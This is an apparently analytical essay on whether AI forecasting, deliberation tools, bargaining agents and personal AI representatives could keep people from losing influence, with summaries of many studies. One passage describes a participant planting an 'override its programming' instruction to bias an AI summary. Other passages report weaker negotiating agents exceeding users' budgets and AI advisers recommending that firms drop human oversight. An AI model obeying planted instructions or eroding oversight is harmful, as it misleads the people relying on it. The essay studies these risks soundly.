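Forecasts about 2040 take years to check, so Duvenaud proposes training a language model only on text from before 1931 and having it forecast the 1940s. Researchers could adjust the prompts and tools around the model until its forecasts improved, then use the same prompts and tools with a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. An ordinary model would not work for the first step because its training data covers the Second World War. Telling it to ignore that information does not reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

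Duvenaud and two colleagues released such a model in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They then gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising it found each one:

$$\text{surprisingness}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

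Here $P(\text{text})$ is the probability the model gives that exact wording. The average rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise for models with early cutoffs, but fairly flat scores for a modern model, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025.

These results show that the models contain less information about later events, but they do not yet show that the models can forecast. A description can also be surprising because it uses a new word, such as "transistor". A harder test would pair each real headline with a false one that a reader in 1930 would have found just as plausible, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability.

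Some later text also leaked into Talkie's training data, probably through mislabelled documents or later footnotes. The model can reproduce a few details about the war and the division of Germany, so it could appear to predict events that were in its training data. Old text is also scarce and badly scanned. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than today's forecasters. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. A method that works on the 1940s could still fail on the 2040s, because every government in the historical record needed its people and future governments may not.

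### A machine that writes a group's opinion

Forecasts do not determine what people want. The best-known attempt to help groups work that out is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

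1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count of those predictions selects the best ones.
4. The participants rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the participants vote again.

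With rankings, nobody gains by claiming to feel more strongly than everyone else. However, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Their predicted votes would then count for less than they should.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator, with a generous bonus for each winning statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority. The machine's bigger advantage is speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

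People's views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, or roughly one person joining the majority in every five discussions. It did not rise in a comparison group of 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. Views converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain the effect more than the AI does.

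The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In divided groups, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. The weight rose to 36% after the criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity, income and region. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. They found no evidence that bias in the machine's statements caused the shifts. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one heard no expert witnesses, and no government had to act on the result.

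Critics have mostly attacked the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to steer a debate towards consensus. A trade union and an employer may understand each other perfectly and still want different things, and a statement both can sign may leave out the wage claim. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political questions.

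Who agrees to take part could also distort the result. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was facilitating it. An assembly on AI regulation that used the Habermas Machine might therefore miss many of the people who most want regulation.

### Better decisions and steered ones

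Later experiments put AI into live conversations, with mixed results. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts the others lacked, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could find the best one only by pooling their facts. An AI facilitator, which was not told who the best candidate was, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement.

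Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously picked the right candidate. With an AI facilitator that messaged the whole group, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and private messages to each member worked equally well. The improvement is large, but its true size is uncertain with so few groups.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI facilitation on groups making a choice with no right answer. Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide money between charities, and their answers were used to split a real $7,200. In two studies with 879 people, AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred to have it, mainly because they felt it included everyone, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

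The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. The analysis was exploratory, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact number. But a shift of that size in a $1 billion city budget would move $55 million, and residents might still be pleased with how fair the meeting was.

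AI can improve political conversations without changing people's positions. In a randomised trial reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online political conversation an assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but their policy positions did not change. Anyone who wants an AI facilitator for a council could require a similar test that compares meetings with and without it to see whether the decisions lean in a particular direction.

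### Input from thousands of people

The groups in these experiments were tiny. Consulting a whole country the traditional way can take decades. Patients, doctors and advocates in the United States spent 20 years reworking the formula for allocating donated kidneys, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*.

Polis, an online tool, collects short statements from participants and lets everyone vote on them. It then groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree. Suppose all 700 people in one group support statement A and all 300 in another oppose it, while 60% of each group supports statement B. An ordinary poll would put A ahead, 70% to 60%. Polis would also show that only B has majority support in both groups.

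Polis handles votes better than the reasons behind them. Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute, uses language models to organise what people write in their own words. The gradual disempowerment paper lists the institute as one of Deger Turan's affiliations. The Habermas Machine could in principle handle more people, since a newer model can take in a thousand opinions at once.

In a large deliberation, participants cannot check an AI's summary against every opinion. Opinions in the Habermas Machine study averaged 65 words, so 10,000 would total 650,000 words and take more than 40 hours to read. A participant can check whether the summary includes her own view, but not whether it represents everyone else's in the right proportions. Auditors could test this by giving the system an invented set of comments in which exactly 30% complain about noise, then checking whether the summary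 reflects that share. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses the shortage of human attention by having AI representatives deliberate for people, which raises other problems.

Participants can also manipulate the summary. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the example of five people answering whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom. One of them uses their answer to tell the model to override its programming and explain the benefits of leaving. In a group of five, the others would probably notice and vote the statement down. But among 10,000 comments, a subtler instruction might bias only a few sentences, and nobody would know what the summary should have contained.

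Another question is who runs these tools, because AI companies are paying for much of the research on tools that citizens might need to control those companies. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to contribute to decisions about AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the programme, found that the teams shared several unspoken assumptions, and suggested that other forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry. Google DeepMind staff wrote the charity study and much of the Habermas Machine paper, while Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported talkie.

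An operator can steer the outcome without falsifying votes by choosing the question, deciding which drafts people see, or instructing the model to prefer "practical" proposals. This is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux described for committees. Publishing the prompts, drafts and vote counts would expose some of this control, and a second operator could check the result by running the same comments through a different model.

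### A plant and its thousand neighbours

Groups with conflicting interests can sometimes trade instead of agreeing. Suppose a polluting plant is worth $100,000 a year to its owner and does $150 of harm to each of 1,000 neighbours. The total harm is $150,000, so stopping the plant would leave people $50,000 better off overall. The neighbours could pay the owner to stop, but if meetings, lawyers and paperwork cost $200 per neighbour, the bargaining costs $200,000 and the plant keeps running.

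If AI systems cut the cost of bargaining to $10 per neighbour, or $10,000 in total, the deal becomes worthwhile. Each neighbour could give the owner $125. The owner would receive $125,000 and be $25,000 better off, while each neighbour would spend $135, including the bargaining cost, to avoid $150 of harm. This is called Coasian bargaining, after the economist Ronald Coase. Douglas thinks that perfect, frictionless trade of this kind would massively weaken many, though not all, existential risks.

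Easier negotiation does not remove the temptation to let others pay. If the owner would accept $110,000, 900 neighbours paying $125 each would be enough, and the other 100 would get clean air without paying. A contract that binds nobody until 900 have signed protects people from paying for a deal that fails, but each neighbour would still prefer to be one of the 100 who don't pay.

Both sides also have reasons to hide what they would accept. Privacy-preserving disclosure could help. The owner and the neighbours would enter their limits into a program that revealed only whether a deal was possible and, if so, a price halfway between the limits. If the owner would take as little as $100,000 and the neighbours would pay up to $150,000, honest entries would set the price at $125,000. But the program wouldn't stop either side from lying about its limit. An owner who claimed to need $140,000 would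 get $145,000, and if the owner claimed $160,000, there would be no deal.

If the two sides asked an AI arbiter to set the price instead, they would want proof that it was neutral. Cryptography or secure hardware could prove that a particular program had run on particular inputs. This would stop the owner from secretly substituting a model that favored one side, but it would not show that the agreed model was fair. The parties could test fairness by giving the model hundreds of similar disputes and swapping the two sides' names and writing styles to see whether the awards changed. This test would only find biases that somebody thought to look for, so it falls short of the provable neutrality that Douglas wants.

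### Nothing to trade

The neighbours have had money so far, but the outcome changes if they lose it or if the law gives them a right to clean air.

| Who holds the right | Bargaining cost per neighbour | Most that each neighbour can pay | Result for each neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner may pollute | $200 | $150 | Plant runs, $150 of harm |
| Owner may pollute | $10 | $150 | Plant stops, neighbour spends $135 |
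| Neighbours may refuse pollution | Any | Any | Plant stops, neighbour pays nothing |
| Owner may pollute | $0 | $20 | Plant runs, $150 of harm |

In the third case, the owner would have to offer the neighbours at least $150,000 for permission, but the plant is worth only $100,000. In the last case, the neighbours have lost their jobs to AI and can raise only $20,000 between them, so they cannot buy out the owner even though bargaining costs nothing. Economists usually measure a harm by what people would pay to avoid it. By that measure, the pollution now does only $20,000 of damage, and keeping the plant open counts as the efficient result, which better bargaining would produce faster.

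Rights protect people without money only while someone enforces them. Duvenaud imagines a family that has opted out of the machine economy and lives comfortably on its own acre. The government or others in the economy come to consider this criminally decadent, because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings. The family can refuse every offer if its title is secure, but if the title depends on a legislature, the companies that want the land can use the same bargaining tools to pool their money and change the law.

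Cheaper coordination could help citizens more than companies. Suppose talks about changing a law cost $200 per participant. Five companies would pay $1,000, which is no obstacle to them, while a million voters would pay $200 million. If the price fell to $10, the companies would save $950 and the voters $190 million, and voters could organise campaigns that were impossible before. This is the best reason to expect these tools to shift influence towards ordinary people, provided that people still have something to bargain with, such as votes, labour, savings or enforceable rights.

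States would use the tools too. A forecasting system that warns citizens about a harmful law could also help a ministry predict which towns will protest against it. A consultation website that records who wrote each comment would give the ministry a list of opponents. Privacy-preserving disclosure is more clearly useful here than in bargaining, since it could let people prove, without giving their names, that they live in the country and have not already voted.

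### When a government listens faster

Even a tool that nobody has captured could do harm by exposing the state to cultural drift, as Kulveit and colleagues fear direct democracy might. Douglas describes the same worry in terms of the influence that citizens and institutions have on each other. Healthy democracies have constitutions, representatives, and citizens who want both, and institutions do much to shape what citizens want. Giving individuals more power strengthens only their influence on institutions.

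Suppose popular chatbots share a slight slant, and support for restricting protest rises from 48% to 53% over a summer before falling back in the winter. A parliament with four-year terms might never act on the change. A government that polled its citizens every week and followed the majority would pass the restriction in August, and by winter the people who had changed their minds would find it harder to campaign for repeal. Requiring two majorities a year apart would filter out such a swing, but it would also delay urgent decisions and would not stop a slant that lasted.

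Mediation could itself cause such swings. Support for easier asylum shifted by 12 points in the virtual assembly after one round of discussion. Perhaps people were responding to good arguments, as deliberation is meant to allow, but anyone who ran that process for a whole electorate would have considerable power, even if their intentions were honest.

The other weakness is that none of these tools gives a government a reason to act on the results. A ministry funded by AI revenue could receive a perfect summary of what its citizens want and an accurate forecast of what will happen to them, and still do nothing. In the charity experiment, the groups had influence because Parisi and colleagues had promised beforehand to donate according to the groups' answers. Governments could make similar promises while they still depend on their citizens, by giving an assembly legal control over part of a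 budget or the power to force a vote in parliament. A town council could try this now with its parks budget, and researchers could compare its spending with that of similar towns that only asked residents for their opinions.

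## Would a loyal AI representative for each person preserve human influence?

Greenblatt proposes giving every person an AI representative that advises them, acts on their instructions, and is about as good as the AI systems working for companies and governments. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he wrote that this would resolve most of the concern if people got their representatives before they lost their power. Residents who want a say over a parks budget, for example, would still need a council that is willing to listen.

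A representative would invest its client's savings as skilfully as a bank invests its own money. It would warn a shareholder when managers had stopped answering to shareholders, or a voter when a proposed law would make later elections meaningless. It would also tell its client when she was making a mistake by her own standards, unless she asked it not to.

Greenblatt wrote his list for people who worry most about gradual disempowerment, though he expects more harm from misaligned AI. He doubts that people's loss of economic value would disempower everyone, but he finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with most of the power.

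### Retraining a model without owning a copy

The company that trains a model decides whose interests the model serves when they conflict. Greenblatt wants a law or norm that makes AI companies let outside firms retrain their models to serve users. Instructions in a prompt would not change a model enough for this, so he wants the outside firms to have much deeper access.

- *Full fine-tuning.* The outside firm can change any of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
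- *Forward and backward passes.* The firm can run any text through the model and calculate how each weight should change to improve the result.
- *Per-token losses.* The firm can score each piece of a reply separately. For example, it could penalise the one sentence in which the model steers a user towards a sponsor's product.
- *New heads and probes.* The firm can attach small components that read the model's internal activity, perhaps to detect when it is flattering the user.

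Firms would do all this through an interface, without ever receiving a copy of the weights. Outside inspectors would check that the AI company had not tampered with the interface. Greenblatt suggests it might be more robust for AI companies to deposit their weights with several secure third parties, which would run the interface instead. Many firms could then compete to offer the version that served users most faithfully, just as web browsers compete while sharing Google's Chromium software.

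Releasing the weights would allow the same retraining, but nobody could recall the copies or see how people used them. AI companies would also lose more income, so they would resist it more. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) adds that open weights do not make users equal, because computing power and engineering skill then become the scarce inputs. Users who access a model through a company's servers avoid that expense but depend on the company, which controls updates. A careless update could weaken every representative built on the model at once.

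The retrained models would also need a safeguard against misuse that works separately from their weights, such as screening requests, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Greenblatt wants strict limits on help with biological weapons and similar dangers, and few limits on anything else. Otherwise a company could call it "misuse" when representatives campaigned to regulate AI companies. He wants companies to follow a common misuse standard and sell access as a commodity, or at least publish their rules for banning users.

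Some readers of the post doubted that fine-tuning access would achieve much, because AI companies would keep their profits and still use stronger models internally than they sell. To narrow the gap between internal and public models, Greenblatt proposes pressing companies to release models more often. Another reader pointed out that companies already train models to be helpful, and that users can put personal information in a prompt. Laine disagreed, expecting that a model would need training for each user to serve that user well.

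### The interventions he ranks lower

Greenblatt judged proposals by how much they would help for the effort involved, and put several popular ones further down.

- *Making people who use AI more productive.* Companies already have huge incentives to do this. It might slightly prolong the period in which human work matters, but it would also speed up AI development.
- *Local and open models.* He thinks they would struggle to compete with the big companies' models, and that forcing companies to release very capable weights would be dangerous.
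- *AI-assisted contracts, coordination and government.* These would help preserve the rule of law, but he finds them hard to advance now.
- *Redistribution and keeping democracy.* Both are good, but he expects less return from working on them today.
- *System-wide alignment.* He considers it relatively hard, and thinks people could later pool money and have their representatives research it.

Drago and Laine would rank the first of these near the top. Kulveit and colleagues would object most to the last, since they think the other responses need a theory of what a healthy society should preserve. Leaving that theory to the representatives is risky because, if they arrive late, people will have to negotiate the most important laws without it.

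### Copying whatever the powerful do

The proposal rests on an argument from the mathematics of games called strategy stealing. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI system with different goals controls 1%. If people divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and as good at using them as the AI system, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI system. People would then keep 99%. In Greenblatt's version, the rivals are companies, governments and the very rich. People with equally good advice could copy these rivals' investments and political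 tactics, and so keep their own share.

This works only under fairly strong assumptions:

- People's representatives are about as capable as their rivals' AI systems and arrive at about the same time.
- The representatives are loyal, with no hidden bias towards the company that built them or the government that licensed them.
- Strategies that work for a large fortune also work for a small one, or small owners can pool their money cheaply.
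- What people own keeps its value, and the law keeps protecting it.
- People are willing to do what their rivals do, such as reinvesting nearly all their income.
- Nobody can gain by threatening destruction. A company whose machines need no drinking water can threaten to poison a river, and the people who drink from it cannot copy the threat.
- Years of advice and persuasion do not change what people want in ways they would have rejected at the start.

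### From half to 30%

A modest difference in returns is enough to break the argument. Suppose people hold half of all assets and earn 5% a year after inflation, while companies that AI systems run for themselves hold the other half and earn 8%. If people start with a share $s$ and earn a return $r$, and everyone else earns $R$, people's share after $t$ years is

$$\frac{s(1+r)^t}{s(1+r)^t+(1-s)(1+R)^t}$$

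| Years | People's share of all assets | People's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 time |
| 30 | 30% | 4.3 times |
| 50 | 20% | 11 times |
| 100 | 6% | 132 times |

People get richer throughout, so their disempowerment is relative. It could still hurt them in absolute terms if something they need is in fixed supply. In the first 30 years, total wealth grows about 7.2-fold, while people's wealth more than quadruples. If land prices rose as fast as total wealth, people could buy 40% less land than at the start.

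Better advice from an AI representative would close the wealth gap between people and AI-run companies only if bad advice had caused it. Both might earn 8% on their investments, but people's wealth would grow more slowly if they spent about three percentage points of that return on food, housing and holidays while the companies reinvested everything. A representative could recommend spending nothing, but its client would be right to refuse.

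Most individuals could also lose out while people as a group kept half of all assets. A comment on Kulveit's reply to Greenblatt cites Thomas Piketty's book on inequality, *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, for the point that larger fortunes tend to earn higher returns. Even if everyone had an equally intelligent adviser, the richest could use strategies that require a large starting sum.

Most people's main asset is their ability to work, and copying an investor's strategy can't protect it. A 30-year-old with $20,000 in savings who expects to earn $50,000 a year until she is 65 has $1.75 million in future wages, so her savings are only about 1% of that. If AI replaces her at work tomorrow, her representative can imitate the best investor in the world, but it will have only $20,000 to invest. She would have needed to trade some of her bargaining power for lasting assets or rights while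 employers still wanted her. Greenblatt's third recommendation, raising public awareness, is partly meant to get people to negotiate while they still have that power.

### Companies and states would have representatives too

Four days after Greenblatt's post, Kulveit (2025) replied in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He imagines, purely for illustration, a world in which individuals have 60% of all agency, companies 20% and states 20%. The individuals' share would rise if only they received AI representatives. But he sees no reason why AI companies and governments wouldn't have representatives too, and he expects them to buy far more computing power for theirs.

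Someone who sues a large company already faces better lawyers. Kulveit thinks AI would make the contest more unequal because the company would gain more from it than the individual. Today the company's lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outthink them. The company also has to divide its thinking among many employees, who misunderstand each other and lose information. With AI, it could buy much stronger reasoning than its opponent can afford, and its AI systems could share everything they know.

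Coordination would remain a problem even if nobody's AI were smarter than anyone else's, because a company's thousand AI systems can all pursue one goal while the representatives of a thousand citizens each pursue a different one. Suppose a rule earns a company $50 million a year by costing ten million people $5 each. The company can sensibly spend $10 million on AI to defend the rule, but no individual's representative should spend more than $5 fighting it. If all ten million people contributed $2 each, they would have twice the company's budget, but if only one in twenty did, they would have a tenth of it. A reader replied that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than people do. That would help here, although each person would still save $2 by letting the others pay.

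Kulveit thinks representatives would help somewhat, but he concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. His other objection is that a representative pursues what its client wants, and economic solutions tend to ignore how culture shapes those wants.

### When one side has the better agent

Kulveit urged anyone hopeful about AI representatives to study bargaining between AI systems of unequal ability. His group had cut its experiments to almost nothing for lack of money, but others have since run several.

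The experiment closest to real life is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then AI agents haggled on their behalf without consulting them again. In the version of the market where the deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic secretly ran other versions in which each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time.

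People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. But people gave the two models' deals nearly identical ratings for fairness. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A citizen with a weaker representative might therefore never complain.

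*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated haggling over real products, including cars and houses. It compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Weak sellers took in 9.5% less on average, and weak buyers paid roughly 2% more, or $600 on a $30,000 car. The weak models were already old, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that the weaker side did worse. Weaker agents also disobeyed their users more often. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

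Another simulation suggests that buying the most capable model does not always secure the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations among nine models. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company bargained, swapping their buyer and seller roles changed the split of the gains by about 17 percentage points. When the models came from different companies, ability predicted the split poorly, and the most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models.

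The same experiment gives some support for a guaranteed minimum standard. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. A decent free representative might protect people from the worst deals, even if richer people's representatives still got more of the gains.

The agents' instructions also affected the split in Liang and Xu's experiment, where differences in how patient the instructions made them explained 90% of the variation that the design produced. This is a problem for people with little money, because a representative can pretend that its client is happy to wait, but the client still has to pay her rent if the bluff fails.

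Imas, Lee and Misra's *Agentic Interactions* found that when people wrote their own agents' instructions, results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly, and depended partly on who had written the instructions. They call skill at instructing agents "machine fluency" and consider it a new source of inequality (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025). In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, perhaps because Claude had interviewed everyone in the same way first. Good interviews might therefore help people who are bad at writing instructions.

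Even a capable agent can bargain badly for its client. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in negotiations where the seller knew more than the buyer, which should have helped the seller. With all five models, the buyer got more than half of the gains. A model that has learned to be candid with everyone may disclose what its client wants kept private. A good representative would need to keep secrets without lying, and training for general helpfulness may not teach that.

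### Control or results

People may also have to choose between steering their representative and getting the best results from it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and one with a delegate that could take over a turn. The same AI model filled all three roles.

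When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate. Yet only the delegate seemed to improve results. Groups in an earlier study without AI had achieved about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by about eight percentage points, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People using the adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions in favour of cautious swaps like one chip for one chip.

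Delegates did not exploit people who played without help. Those people also did better, gaining 21.6% more, because the delegates' offers created better trades for everyone. But everyone in a group had access to the same model, so the experiment cannot show what happens when one player has a stronger model than the others.

If the result holds in real markets, people who insist on approving every decision will fall behind rivals who don't. They could keep their wealth by letting the representative act alone, but they would have less say in how it made the money. Someone who wanted her pension fund to avoid weapons companies might not learn until a year later that it had invested in one. She could set firm limits in advance, but her returns would be somewhat lower.

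Using a representative may also change how others treat its client. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), proposers labelled as human offered 3.17 points to opponents labelled as human, but 2.49 to opponents labelled as AI systems acting for someone. Proposers labelled as AI also offered less to opponents labelled as AI than to those labelled as human. Clients would avoid these lower offers by hiding their use of AI, but the people they bargain with may reasonably want to know whether they are dealing with a person.

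### A representative that votes

Some proposals would let AI representatives vote on people's behalf. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) imagines giving every citizen an AI agent that reads each bill and votes according to the citizen's preferences. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) applies the idea to companies, where AI representatives would cast each shareholder's votes. This could restore some influence to people whose investment funds now vote for them without consulting them.

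AI representatives can predict most people's votes correctly and still produce an unfair result. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested how well AI models could predict survey respondents' votes in three US presidential elections from their race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted about 85% of votes correctly, and its estimate of the overall Democratic share was only 3.1 points off. But it underestimated men's support for the Democrats by 10.6 points and overestimated women's by 3.5 points. Over the three elections, the gap it predicted between men and women was about three times the real gap.

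Asking Claude five times about each respondent hardly helped, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of them. An instruction not to under-represent racial groups roughly doubled Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020, from 12.4 points to 25.8. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42% with almost no loss of accuracy.

A real representative could ask its client what she thinks. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests something closer to this with volunteers in Brazil, who chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates in 2022. Models fine-tuned on these choices predicted people's other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone agreed with the candidate on their own political side. This gives some support to the claim that representatives can learn individual views, but predicting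 a person's choices correctly does not give a model permission to vote for them.

People's preferences can also conflict with their interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes a representative that follows its client's stated preferences from one that pursues the client's long-term interests. Suppose a woman opposes a tax on AI companies, and her representative predicts that without the tax the government will cut the income she lives on. Voting against the tax respects her opinion, even if a slanted chatbot shaped part of it, while voting for it gives a lot of power to whoever taught the representative what her interests are. In Greenblatt's version, the representative avoids this choice by explaining the likely consequences and letting her decide, which works for a few important votes but not for thousands of bills.

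### Training, payment and people with nothing to trade

The hardest practical problem, which a reader of Greenblatt's post raised, is that somebody has to train loyal representatives for people who cannot pay, and then fund their computing power. A government is the obvious candidate, but it could require representatives to put the law before their clients, which would seem reasonable at first, and then change the law. The programme would also threaten powerful groups, which could weaken it in the years before it began.

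The same reader argued that while AI systems are still limited, skilled lawyers and officials will get more out of them than a tired worker with no time for politics. By the time AI is good enough that the user's skill no longer matters, the worker may already have lost her power. Greenblatt accepts that good representatives might come too late, but thinks pressure on AI companies could get them built sooner.

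Even a perfect representative can only use the resources and rights its client has. If she has no job, savings or useful skills, it cannot bargain for a higher wage. It can still claim benefits she did not know about, contest an unlawful eviction and help her vote, but only while the state honours the rights involved. If the state stops honouring them, copying the strategies of powerful people will not help a client who has no resources.

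Several proposals would make the contest less unequal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions free baseline services, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. Matching agents by ability would be easier in a marketplace than in a tax dispute, where a citizen cannot choose a weaker opponent. A reader of Kulveit's post suggested that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and have the representatives debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. That would limit the advantage of wealth inside the debate but leave the government in charge of the rules.

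One reply to these worries is that powerful groups such as politicians, companies and courts compete with one another, and even a dominant faction has to win support from others to pass a law. If several of these groups have strong AI systems, some will probably defend the programme because their rivals want to capture it. Rivalry has protected ordinary people before, but largely because the rivals needed their votes, work or money. Without that need, two AI companies fighting over a tax might settle their dispute in a way that harms citizens.

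A government could use the rivalry while politicians still need voters. It could license several competing suppliers of representatives, pay them from a fund that ministers cannot cut on their own, and let citizens switch supplier at any time. People often fail to notice when an agent gets them a worse deal, so independent testers would also need to run the same negotiations with every supplier's representative and publish the results.

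## What technical research do the agendas add to ordinary alignment work?

Much of the technical research that the agendas call for studies groups of people, institutions and AI systems instead of one system and its user. Even if alignment work made each AI representative perfectly loyal to its owner, two of them could still leave both owners worse off.

### Two firms with faithful advisers

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each must decide whether people should check its AI systems' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that give it up. The profits below, in millions of dollars a year, are invented to match that expectation. If both firms drop oversight, competition forces them to pass most of the savings on to customers, and they both pay for mistakes that nobody caught.

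| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps oversight | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| Firm A drops oversight | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Two firms each ask their own AI system whether to keep oversight. Firm A's system calculates that dropping oversight earns 4 instead of 3 if firm B keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 if firm B drops it, so the system recommends dropping oversight. Firm B's system does the same, and both firms earn 2 when they could have earned 3 by keeping oversight. Neither system lied or disobeyed, and making them more faithful to their owners would not change the result.

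Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they also know some ways out. Suppose the firms compete every year, and each keeps oversight until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A firm that drops it first earns 4 once and 2 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. If the firm values next year's profit at $\delta$ times this year's, it does better by keeping oversight when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;4+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

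which holds if $\delta$ is at least one half. Most companies value next year's money at far more than half of this year's, so two firms that can see each other's choices could well keep oversight. But it is hard to tell from outside whether a rival's reviewers are really reviewing anything, and in an industry of a thousand firms, somebody will probably cheat.

A fine of more than $1 million a year for dropping oversight would also work. Faithful AI systems might even advise both owners to lobby for one, which is the best defense of one-operator alignment. But the owners would agree only because oversight raises their joint profits in this example. If both firms earned 5 without oversight, they would have no reason to lobby for the fine, and any harm would fall on workers and customers, who are not in the table.

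Removing competition between firms would not solve every problem. Douglas points out that even if a single world government could regulate competition, people inside the government would still compete through coalition building, flattery and vote-buying.

### Simulated societies

AI systems can now play games like this in large numbers. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. Each model then turned its own strategies into code. The researchers could run the resulting 9,216 strategies in groups of up to 256 without querying a model for every move.

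In one of the games, each player has one unit of money and can keep it or pay it into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all $n$ players. If $n_c$ players pay in, each player receives

$$\frac{2n_c}{n}+k$$

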